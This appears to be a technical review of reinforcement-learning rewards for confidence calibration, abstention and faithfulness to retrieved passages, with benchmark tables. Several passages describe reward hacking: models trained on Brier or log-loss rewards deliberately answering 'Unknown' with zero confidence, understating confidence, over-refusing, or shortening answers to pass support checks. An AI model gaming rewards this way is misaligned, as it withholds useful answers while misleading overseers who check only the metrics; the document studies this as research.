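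In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retested RLCR and the method of Wu and colleagues on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B, a reward for right answers alone gave 56.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.40. The two methods each gave about 54.8% accuracy, with calibration errors of 0.22 and 0.23 respectively. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLCR gave 52.1% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the reward for right answers alone. The formula does not reward a model for giving up accuracy, so the loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning two skills at once.

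Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. When the answer is right, it penalises any gap between the model's confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. On the Llama model this brought accuracy back to 56.7% and lowered the calibration error from RLCR's 0.29 to 0.25. The extra terms also make the stated confidence less honest, because the model gets the highest expected reward by claiming less than its true chance of being right. If both terms have a weight of 1, the best claim for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is about 48%. That may help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to overstate their confidence.

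### Scoring rules that reward wrong answers

Log loss is another well-known proper scoring rule. It scores a right answer by $\ln q$ and a wrong one by $\ln(1-q)$. If it replaces the Brier score in RLCR, an honest claim earns on average

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p=60\%$, the expected reward for an honest attempt is −0.07. The model could instead earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", and stating zero confidence. Deliberately answering wrong earns more than an honest attempt until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

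With log loss, a right answer given with low confidence can score worse than a wrong one. A model that honestly claims 1% confidence and turns out to be right gets 1 point for the answer but loses 4.6 for the low confidence. Under the Brier score it would lose only 0.98, so a right answer would still score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that a scoring rule avoids this problem if the penalty for an unexpected success never exceeds the reward for being right. The Brier score meets this condition, but log loss doesn't because its penalty has no upper limit.

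They found no clear sign that models exploit this on real questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find clear signs of it when they compared many rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

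| Reward | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 95% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answers and log loss | 94% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Right answers and double Brier score | 95% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Right answers and Brier score (RLCR) | 95% | 51% | 63% | 20% |

When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy vanished, because an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect score if the model states zero confidence. Log loss alone had the same effect. Doubling the weight of the Brier score makes deliberate failure more rewarding when the chance of success is below 50%, compared with 65% for log loss. It also did less damage than log loss on HotpotQA, where both rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. Both barely changed accuracy on easy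 BigMath problems but reduced it to zero on DeepMath. Some of these models ended up replying "Unknown" with zero confidence to questions they could have attempted, which would look like honesty to anyone who checked only the calibration figures.

Tan and colleagues divided log loss by about 5.3, which removes the incentive to fail deliberately whenever the model's chance of being right is above 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of the first row. They also prove that any reward that never favours deliberate failure or a dishonest percentage is an average over thresholds of the kind Wu and colleagues used, plus at most a fixed bonus for being right.

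The choice among safe rewards affects both confidence and accuracy. The Brier score penalizes confidence that is 20 points too high as much as confidence that is 20 points too low. Other rules penalize one side more, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the direction the theory predicted. Although safe in theory, the rule with the heaviest penalty for overconfidence reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33%.

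### When the documents fall short

These rewards concern whether an answer is right. A search assistant also has to detect when its documents don't contain the answer, even if it could guess correctly from memory. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains this skill by withholding evidence.

They ran several search systems on each question so that the irrelevant passages would vary in how closely they related to the subject. For half of the examples, they made sure the prompt contained the supporting passage. For the other half, they replaced it with a distracting passage, because a random one would have been too easy to spot.

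The model must either quote its evidence or declare that the evidence is insufficient, and then answer. Its reward builds up in stages:

- 0.5 for the correct format, without which it earns nothing;
- 1 more for judging correctly whether the evidence is sufficient;
- if it correctly judged the evidence sufficient, a further amount for how closely its quotation and answer match the reference text.

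After declaring the evidence insufficient, the model may still offer an answer from memory, which doesn't affect its reward. If a perfect quotation and answer add 1 point in total, a model that can supply both should claim the evidence is sufficient whenever it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that it is. Ground-GRPO's refusal reward sets a slightly higher threshold of 40% for a similar model.

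The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. "Answered" is the share of answerable questions that a version got right, and "declined" is the share of unanswerable questions on which it admitted that information was missing, both as judged by a language model.

| Training | QASPER answered | QASPER declined | HotpotQA answered | HotpotQA declined |
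|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 79% | 42% | 90% | 61% |
| Imitation | 62% | 67% | 84% | 44% |
| Trust-Align | 37% | 61% | 11% | 97% |
| ARENA | 74% | 21% | 91% | 39% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 74% | 75% | 92% | 66% |

Trust-Align made the model refuse nearly every question on HotpotQA. ARENA, a reinforcement learning method whose reward does not account for missing evidence, made the same model answer questions it should have declined. Zhao and colleagues' method did best overall with this model, although a plain prompt came within four points of its total accuracy on HotpotQA.

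Their results with Llama-3.1-8B are less encouraging. On HotpotQA, training raised the share of answerable questions the model got right from 27% to 89%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer from 89% to 45%. They ran each experiment once, and the method requires someone to mark the key sentences for every training question.

### Confidence in long answers

A biography or a summary contains many claims, and a single refusal or confidence percentage can't cover them all. For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave the main reward only if a language model found every claim supported. This favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims has a 77% chance of being fully supported, and an answer with 14 claims has a 49% chance.

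On FACTS Grounding, the share of MiMo-7B's answers with no unsupported claim rose from 35% to 79%, but the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 5.4 despite a small penalty for thin answers. Trained Qwen3-4B models also refused about 30% of requests for biographies, and the scoring counted an answer with no claims as correct.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, attach confidence to the reasoning instead. They let a model reason freely about a question, then check the claims in each step against search results and label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer so that it depends only on the reliable steps. They then train the model to imitate the sequence of steps, labels and revised answer, and smaller models learn further from a larger one. The method uses no reward, so it is an alternative to reinforcement learning.

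Their measure, VeriScore, combines the share of claims that search results support with the number of supported claims, so a short, safe answer can't score well. Averaged over five sets of questions, the scores were:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on VeriScore | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Imitation with reliability labels | 69.1 | 71.8 |

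Learning from a larger model raised Qwen3-8B further, to 70.6. VeriScore also supplied the training labels, which inflates the score in the last row, but the reinforcement learning in the row above had the same advantage because it used VeriScore as a reward. The difference may be partly because the labels identify which claims to drop, which a single score for a long answer doesn't do.

### How often current models guess

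Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds one point to the main score, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on these difficult questions.

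The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures from October and November 2026 differ enormously:

| Model and reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
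| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The two lowest rates are also the lowest on the whole Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The rates are for finished products, so they can't be credited to any of the rewards above. They also change with the settings, as the two rows for Gemini 4 Carbon show.

A high guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. If every guess is wrong, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest makes 10 mistakes per 100 questions, while one that knows 40% and guesses on a fifth of the rest makes 12. A user who can't tell which answers are guesses may prefer the first model, while one who needs to know when to look elsewhere may prefer the second.

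Kalai and colleagues argued that separate tests of hallucination would change little as long as the main rankings still rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives this benchmark 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing. If a model gets half the questions right and declines the rest, guessing on one more raises its combined score only if the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. The firm argues for penalizing wrong answers only on questions of factual knowledge, because in work such as coding an attempt that may fail can still be useful.

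## How is a model trained to follow a source that contradicts its memory?

If a page gives 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened and a model remembers 1889, the model may ignore the page. Training it to follow the page takes thousands of examples of such conflicts. Natural examples are hard to collect because someone has to know both what the model remembers and where a page contradicts it, so researchers create them.

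### Swapping the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the method that much later work borrows. Their software takes a passage that contains the answer to a question and replaces that answer throughout with another name, date, number or place of the same type. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the original passage records a declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The altered passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan", so the model should answer "Taiwan", but it still answered "Germany".

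They summarise such results with the memorisation ratio:

$$M=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer despite the swap, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly from the original passages. After the swap, it gives the original answer to 30, the substitute to 45 and something else to 25. Its memorisation ratio is 30/(30 + 45), or 40%.

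The ratio excludes the 25 other answers, so a model that mostly writes nonsense can still have an excellent ratio. The ratio also means little for questions whose original answer the model never knew, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Longpre and colleagues avoided that problem by counting only questions the model had answered correctly before the swap.

In their tests, on questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They then trained by plain imitation, enlarging the training set by 25% with altered passages that had the substitutes as the correct answers. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered passages with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, presumably because the model made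 better use of the passage.

However, people rated only 84% of swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and the rest of the passage often still points to the old answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In the earlier one, models kept to their memorised answer in 47% of cases when the passage contained a swapped entity. In the later one, models followed fluent, purpose-written counter-evidence 96% of the time. The number of passages also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a model trained to read many passages at once. A high memorisation ratio on swapped text is therefore a poor guide to how often a search assistant ignores real pages.

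### Can the model already answer both ways?

At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang and colleagues proposed extending alignment from human preferences to reliance on evidence. In their method, Trustworthy-Alignment, they counted a model as trustworthy if it answers from the supplied passage alone. This goal makes sense only if the passages are reliable. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows sometimes, so they first checked whether models could answer from either the passage or memory.

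Three 7-billion-parameter models received an altered passage and three options: the substitute answer, the original answer and "None of the above". Each model's preference was measured by the probability it gave each option's letter. Llama-2-7b and its chat version gave the substitute and the original almost equal probabilities. Vicuna favoured the substitute but still gave the original a probability of about 25%.

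Near-equal probabilities could also come from a model that doesn't understand multiple-choice questions and is guessing. The chat model's written answers are better evidence. Before any training, 46% of them contained the passage's answer and 30% contained the remembered one.

Later work supports the premise. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, recorded the internal activity of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and computed the average difference between when it followed the passage and when it followed memory. Adding that difference back while the untrained model wrote its answers raised the share that followed the passage from 46.7% to 56.9%. DPO training raised it to 75.9% on the same questions, so the adjustment recovered about a third of DPO's gain. Subtracting the difference from the DPO-trained model removed most of the gain, but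 it also left more answers that did not clearly follow either source, 41% compared with 27%.

### A reward for the passage's answer

The judge in Trustworthy-Alignment is a program that searches each finished answer for two strings:

| The answer contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| The passage's answer only | +3 |
| Neither answer | −1 |
| The remembered answer, alone or with the passage's | −3 |

PPO then trains the policy on this reward, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also subtract 2 from the reward for any answer that collapses into repetition. Without this deduction, a string of blank lines would get −1, which is higher than the −3 for answering from memory, and would add little to the KL penalty once the policy had started to produce it. The deduction lowers its reward to −3 as well. To encourage variety early on, they start with a high sampling temperature, which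 makes unlikely words more common, and lower it steadily to zero.

Because the score depends on a string match, the answer "The page gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889" gets −3, even though it is both faithful to the page and true. An answer that ignores the page gets the same score. "It did not open in 1899" gets +3, although it contradicts the page.

With a plain instruction to use the passage, GPT-4 gave the substitute in 77% of its answers, but Zhang and colleagues still report a memorisation ratio of 76% because it often gave the remembered fact as well. The printed formula can't produce that ratio, since its maximum is 56% when $p_s$ is 77%. Their detailed results for Llama-2-7b-chat fit a slightly different calculation, which divides the number of answers containing the remembered fact by the number containing the remembered fact, the substitute or both.

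### What it achieved and what it cost

They trained the models on Natural Questions with original and altered passages, then tested each model on altered passages for questions it could answer correctly from memory. The table gives the share of answers that contain the passage's answer, which they call exact match, with the memorisation ratio in brackets.

| Model | Instruction only | Supervised fine-tuning | Trustworthy-Alignment |
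|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 10.2% (83.4%) | 92.3% (1.6%) | 82.9% (1.7%) |
| Vicuna-7b | 48.8% (39.6%) | 93.1% (1.1%) | 91.2% (2.0%) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 46.0% (40.0%) | 92.4% (1.2%) | 94.9% (0.7%) |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on only one of the three models, by 2.5 points. The chat model's score also rose from 46.0% to 62.2% without training when the prompt presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

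The stronger argument for reinforcement learning is that it changed the models' other behavior less than imitation did. The chat model trained by imitation replied with bare names and no full stop, while the one trained by reinforcement learning kept writing sentences. In a blind comparison, 33 people found the reinforcement-trained model more fluent and closer to the original model's style. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chat model fell from 21.7% to 17.1% after reinforcement learning with Trustworthy-Alignment and to 14.1% after imitation. Its scores on two general knowledge and science tests rose by about 3 points. Vicuna lost less than a point on every benchmark after reinforcement learning, but lost 6.2 points on GSM8K after imitation. Llama-2-7b was the exception, as imitation lowered its scores less than reinforcement learning did on most of the tests.

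A model with 1.3 billion parameters learned little. Only 24.0% of its answers contained the passage's answer, yet its memorisation ratio was fairly low, at 14.3%, because at least 72% of its answers contained neither the passage's answer nor the memorised one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of exploration, meaning that the small model seldom produced the passage's answer and so seldom earned the reward. Their temperature schedule was meant to encourage exploration, but when a chat model was trained at a fixed temperature, 96.1% of its answers contained the passage's answer, slightly more than with the schedule, and its memorisation ratio was 1.1%.

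They also tested the trained models on ConflictQA, for which GPT-4 wrote fluent counter-evidence. The task is multiple choice, and the figures are the share of questions on which the model chose the option the evidence supported.

| Model | Test | Instruction only | Supervised fine-tuning | Trustworthy-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | PopQA | 71.4% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| | StrategyQA | 60.0% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
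| Vicuna-7b | PopQA | 79.2% | 90.7% | 66.1% |
| | StrategyQA | 67.0% | 71.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | PopQA | 74.1% | 85.3% | 66.1% |
| | StrategyQA | 73.5% | 73.7% | 64.9% |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method generalises well and improves the accuracy of Llama-2-7b and Vicuna on both tests, but their table shows that Vicuna's accuracy on PopQA fell by 13 points. The chat model, their best on Natural Questions, got worse on both tests. Vicuna and the chat model also have identical PopQA results to two decimal places (66.14% accuracy and a 12.24% memorisation ratio), which looks like a copying error. If so, the paper doesn't show which model the numbers belong to.

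### The convergence theorem

The paper also states a theorem that the best policy under the full reward, which includes the KL and collapse penalties, is also the best policy under the string-match reward alone. But a KL penalty normally changes the best policy, as the formula in the opening section shows.

The proof relies on a 1999 result about reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Each state $s$, here the text written so far, has a number $\Psi(s)$, and the learner's extra reward at each step is the change in that number. Over a whole answer, the extra rewards add up to $\Psi(\text{end})-\Psi(\text{start})$. If $\Psi$ has the same value at the end of every answer, the total reward for every answer changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

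Zhang and colleagues choose

$$\Psi(s)=g(s)-b\log\frac{P_\pi(s)}{P_{\pi_0}(s)}$$

where $g$ is the collapse penalty and the fraction compares how probable the text is under the trained policy and the starting one. This does reproduce both penalties step by step. However, its value at the end of an answer depends on the answer, so the payments favour some answers over others. The appendix matches two recursive equations for expected future reward without checking that they agree where an answer ends, and they don't. $\Psi$ also contains the policy being trained, so it shifts with every update, whereas the 1999 result needs a fixed function of the state.

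A small example refutes the theorem as stated. Suppose the page gives 1899, and the starting policy outputs 1899 half the time and 1889 the other half. Under the string-match reward alone, the best policy always outputs 1899. With a KL penalty of weight $b$, on which the theorem places no limit, the best policy outputs 1899 with probability $1/(1+e^{-6/b})$, which is only 65% at $b=10$.

At the weight actually used, $b=0.05$, the error hardly matters. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the passage's answer by $e^{120}$, about $10^{52}$, so it gives that answer practically always. The collapse penalty is harmless too, because a clean answer scores 3 and a repetitive one at most 1.

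Training may not reach the optimum even when it is known, as the 1.3-billion-parameter model shows. The theorem bounds how far the trained policy can fall short by $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining error and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. But the experiments used $\gamma=1$, which makes the denominator zero and the bound undefined, so the evidence that the method works comes from the experimental results.

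### Preference pairs

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also trains a model to follow a source that contradicts its memory, but without sampling answers from the model. In each training pair, the preferred answer follows a passage whose facts have been altered, and the rejected answer follows the real facts. Because the training data supplies the faithful answer, the model doesn't have to generate it first.

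The benchmark ConFiQA has 18,000 questions based on about 30,000 facts about popular subjects from the database Wikidata. GPT-4 wrote the passages and questions, and the entities were swapped. Some questions need one fact and others a chain of two to four. In one example, the altered passages make the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. When the question is who the head of state of Moore's country is, the preferred answer follows the passages to Komšić and the rejected one arrives at Charles III.

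On single-fact questions, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B. When every fact in a chain was false, Qwen2-7B's share rose from 10.0% to 54.9%. An answer that also names the real fact does not count as following the passage, so a reply that points out the discrepancy fails on ConFiQA, too. Scores on TruthfulQA, which supplies no passage, changed by about 2 points at most.

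Bi and colleagues also report that training Llama-2-7B-chat to imitate the preferred answers raised its score only from 61.5% to 63.2%, and they conclude that DPO captures the signal better. But Zhang and colleagues had used imitation to raise the same model's score from 46.0% to 92.4% on different questions, and Longpre and colleagues had succeeded with imitation in 2021. Bi and colleagues' imitation training was most likely too weak, so their result is little evidence about imitation in general.

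### Synthetic tasks and longer answers

Both methods train on questions with short answers, which can make a model worse at writing long ones. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* that GRPO with a reward for correct short answers taught a model to copy fragments of the passage, even when it was asked for a summary. GPT-4o's rating of the model's long answers fell from 64.3 out of 100 before training to 23.5 after.

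Their method, CANOE, uses 10,000 questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikidata facts. In some the passage gives the answer directly, in others the model has to combine several facts or pick out the relevant passage from a jumble, and in the rest the passage contradicts common knowledge. The policy writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short one, and earns up to three points:

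- 1 if the short answer exactly matches the known one;
- 1 if a model that sees the long answer in place of the passage can still produce the known answer;
- 1 for the correct format.

The middle reward uses a string match to check free text indirectly. If the page gives 1899, "The tower opened in 1899" passes and "The tower opened long ago" should fail. The false date helps because the model might supply the missing date from memory if it were true. But "The tower opened in 1899. Victor Hugo designed it" also passes, because the reward checks only that the long answer contains the needed fact.

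These are the results for Llama-3-8B. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test with counterfactual passages. The search column averages four sets of questions with ordinary retrieved passages. The last column is the share of news summaries in which a support checker found no unsupported statements.

| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | Search questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 64.2% |
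| Imitation of CANOE's data | 70.3% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| Context-DPO | 72.9% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 65.2% |
| CANOE | 80.9% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% |

Imitation scored within 3 points of Context-DPO on ConFiQA, which is another reason to doubt the failed baseline. The collapse on search questions is stronger evidence against imitation. Of the three methods in the table, only CANOE improved all four scores. When Si and colleagues replaced CANOE's counterfactual passages with factual ones, average accuracy on short answers dropped from 73.1% to 67.8%, so deliberate conflicts contributed only part of the gain.

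They also emphasise that their small models outscored GPT-4o on average. That lead comes from short questions with a supplied passage, especially when the passage is false. GPT-4o stayed ahead of the trained Llama model on search questions and on all three tests of longer writing.

### Rewards against pairs

Gupta and Gupta compared nine training recipes from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Among answers that followed either the passage or the model's memory, they measured the share that followed the passage (100% minus the memorisation ratio). On CounterFact, a set of altered facts that none of the recipes trained on, the starting model scored 55.8%. Imitation with conflicting passages raised the score to 62.0%, and DPO on ConFiQA pairs raised it to 64.6%. Five versions of GRPO gained between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Four of them rewarded related qualities, such as correct answers or citations.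 The fifth directly rewarded the model for giving the passage's false answer, much as Trustworthy-Alignment does, and gained 0.8 points in a single run.

On 61% of the training questions, all the sampled answers earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. Gupta and Gupta tried a short round of imitation before GRPO so that the model would produce the wanted answer more often. The share of questions with identical rewards barely changed, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points. They limit their conclusion to these recipes and say it does not cover CANOE. Zhang and colleagues also failed with a model of similar size, which suggests that scale may be part of the reason.

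On ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs, DPO raised the same model from 58.6% to 96.4%, a gain of 38 points compared with 9 on CounterFact. Much of what the model learned therefore seems specific to ConFiQA's style of altered passage.

### Newer rewards

The likelihood reward that Tan and colleagues introduced in 2026 compares an answer's probability with and without its supporting page. It can handle a conflict between page and memory without a list of remembered answers. Suppose that adding the false page raises the probability of "1899" from 0.01 to 0.60 and lowers that of "1889" from 0.90 to 0.35. "1899" scores about 4.1 before the adjustment for length. "1889" has a negative score, which the method rounds up to zero to avoid penalising cases where memory and page disagree. Used alone, the reward therefore favours the page. The combined version rewards only correct answers, so "1899"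 gets no reward.

*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses training data in which some passages contradict the model's memory and others contradict each other. When GRPO trains on both kinds of conflict, the kind that produces larger advantages dominates the updates, so *ReCon* tracks the average size of the advantages for each kind. With five sampled answers and rewards of 1 or 0, a question's average is 0.8 when one answer is right and 0 when none is.

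When the gap between the two kinds grows too large, ReCon generates extra attempts for the weaker one. A kind of conflict that the model had mastered would also show small advantages, so the method draws only on questions where every recent attempt failed. It picks a failed attempt that was uncertain and fairly close to the right answer, returns to a word where the uncertainty jumped, and has the model continue from there. On ConflictBANK, a collection of conflicting evidence, these are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, based on word overlap with the correct answer:

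| Training | Passages disagree | Passage and memory disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment | 77.8 | 73.3 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Extra attempts from scratch accounted for only a small part of this improvement. ReCon had the best overall score on all three models Ma and colleagues tested, but they did not compare it with Context-DPO or CANOE. The comparison also puts Trustworthy-Alignment at a disadvantage because that method trains a model to repeat whatever the passage contains, while ReCon's reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else.

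## Can a model learn when a source deserves belief?

In May 2024, Google's new AI-written search summaries advised people to stir non-toxic glue into their pizza sauce to keep the cheese on (Fortune, 2024). The advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. Another summary recommended eating rocks for their minerals. According to Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, published at the end of that month, the summary about rocks "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that dealt with the question. The site belonged to a geological software company and had republished a satirical article.

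Both answers were supported by a web page, so a support checker would have accepted them, and training a model to always follow its source would make such answers more common. Google mostly changed which content its system uses and when it answers. It limited satire and user-written content, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions that should get no summary. Training the model itself to judge a source is harder, because the right amount of trust depends partly on how reliable such sources usually are, and that information is in neither the question nor the page.

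### Why a fixed rule fails somewhere

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule for handling sources suits every setting. They give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, and multiply the average by 100. A fixed rule is any method that takes no account of how often the sources are right, such as always following the page. If a share $f$ of the pages is right, the rule's average score is

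$$S(f)=f\,S_{\text{right}}+(1-f)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its scores on right and wrong pages. Plotted against $f$, this is a straight line. A rule that scores +70 on right pages and −65 on wrong ones scores 56.5 when nine pages in ten are right, 2.5 when half are, and −51.5 when one in ten is.

Suppose another rule is to ignore the page and answer from memory, which always scores 10. The two rules' score lines cross where 56% of pages are right. Someone who knew the share of right pages could answer from memory below that point and follow the page above it, so their best score would stay at 10 and then rise. With more rules to choose from, the best score follows the upper edge of many straight lines. That edge is always convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards, and any one rule is usually best over only part of the range.

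The mathematics alone proves little, since any rule that isn't the best is by definition worse than some other rule. One fixed rule could even be best in every setting, if it were always clear from a page whether it was true. The argument also assumes that correct pages look the same in every setting, and that incorrect ones do too. The argument is strong because existing methods fall far below the edge in practice.

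Pham Van and Tran tested how well models judge evidence, using a benchmark of questions about facts in Wikidata. The benchmark is called GRACE but is unrelated to the abstention method of that name. Each question comes with four versions of the evidence, which contain the right fact, a wrong fact, both, or no relevant fact. The model's memory stays the same across versions, so only the evidence can change its score. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the methods that followed the evidence or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on right evidence and −57 to −74 on wrong evidence. Two methods that relied first on memory avoided most of that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 on right evidence.

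### What the size of a disagreement reveals

An obvious improvement is to adjust the trust in a page to each question. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, do this without any training. At each token, their method computes the model's probabilities with the page in the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$p(y)\ \propto\ p_{\text{with}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)}{p_{\text{without}}(y)}\right]^{a}$$

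The weight $a$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, so the more they disagree, the more the method shifts the output towards the page.

Suppose 1889 and 1899 are the only candidates for the Eiffel Tower's opening. From memory, the model gives 1889 a probability of 90%. After reading a page with the wrong date, it gives 1899 a probability of 60%. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.21, and AdaCAD raises the probability of 1899 to 72%. If the dates were swapped, so that the page was right and the memory wrong, the numbers would be the same, and AdaCAD would raise the probability of the page's date by the same amount.

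When a page contradicts the model's memory, Bayes' rule can compare two cases, one where the page is right and the memory wrong, and one where the reverse is true. The odds favoring the first case are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is in the first case than in the second. If large disagreements are equally common in both cases, the multiplier is 1, and the size of the disagreement gives no reason to prefer either source.

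Pham Van and Tran tested 267 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly on its own but was given wrong evidence. The model answered wrongly in 19.9% of them with a plain prompt, 47.9% with an older method that uses a fixed weight, and 69.7% with AdaCAD. It answered correctly in only 11–13% with each of the three, so the plain prompt led to fewer wrong answers because the model declined to answer more often. When the evidence was correct, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method, 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the plain prompt.

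AdaCAD's average weight on wrong evidence was almost the same whether the model knew the answer (0.375) or not (0.367). This only partly supports the argument, because both figures come from wrong evidence. A full test would also compare them with the average weight in conflicts where the evidence was right and the model's memory was wrong.

Wang and colleagues were trying to solve a different problem. With Llama3-8B, the older fixed weight raised accuracy on passages with swapped answers from 47.8% to 77.9%, but cut it from 85.7% to 40.2% on TriviaQA, where the passages and the model's memory mostly agree. AdaCAD scored 62.3% and 82.5%, a much better compromise. But the first test counted the swapped answer as correct, and most of the others supplied passages known to contain the right answer, so trusting false pages too much would barely have lowered a method's scores.

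### Notes from memory and a stated prior

Pham Van and Tran's own system needs separate evidence about what the model knows and a prior (an estimate of how often the sources are right), both of which a fixed rule lacks.

Wrong evidence tends to override what a model knows. When Qwen read wrong evidence on questions it could answer by itself, it got only 8.2% right, even though it was allowed to use its own knowledge. The system therefore has the model first write notes that confirm, contradict or add to the facts in the evidence. The model does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows, while its guesses vary. With the notes, Qwen answered 67.0% of the same questions correctly.

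A small network then estimates the chance $p$ that each note is true and gives it a confidence $c$. A true note earns $U\,(1-(1-c)^2)$ and a false one costs $c^2$, where $U$ is 2 for a note that helps to answer the question and 0.25 for one that is true but marginal. With $U=1$ this would be the Brier reward used to train honest percentages. For other values, the best confidence is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=U\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

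so a note with an even chance of being true gets a confidence of 67% if it is useful and 20% if it is marginal. The figure therefore combines the note's reliability with its importance.

The language model reads the evidence and the notes, then writes down what each implies. A separate small classifier estimates the chance that each candidate answer is right. In its training data, the evidence was right in one case out of four, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user states that three sources in four are right, or odds of 3 to 1, the system multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the evidence by nine, so an answer rated at 40% rises to 86%. If the user states that only one source in ten is right, the same 40% answer falls to 18%. The system gives the most probable answer if its chance exceeds 50% and declines to answer otherwise.

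Across all four kinds of evidence, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The system's lead with Qwen was 21 points when half the evidence was right, but it vanished as the share of right evidence approached 100%, where following the source is the best rule. Unlike the other methods, the system was given the true share. Pham Van and Tran partly made up for this by comparing it, at each share, with the method that scored best there.

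They also fixed their predictions in advance and ran the system once on two outside tests. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, most of which Qwen got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain an altered fact, the Llama version beat the plain prompt by 11 points but lost to a method that ignored the document and declined to answer 62% of the questions. The classifier was trained on database facts and misjudged ordinary passages. It gave answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% of them were.

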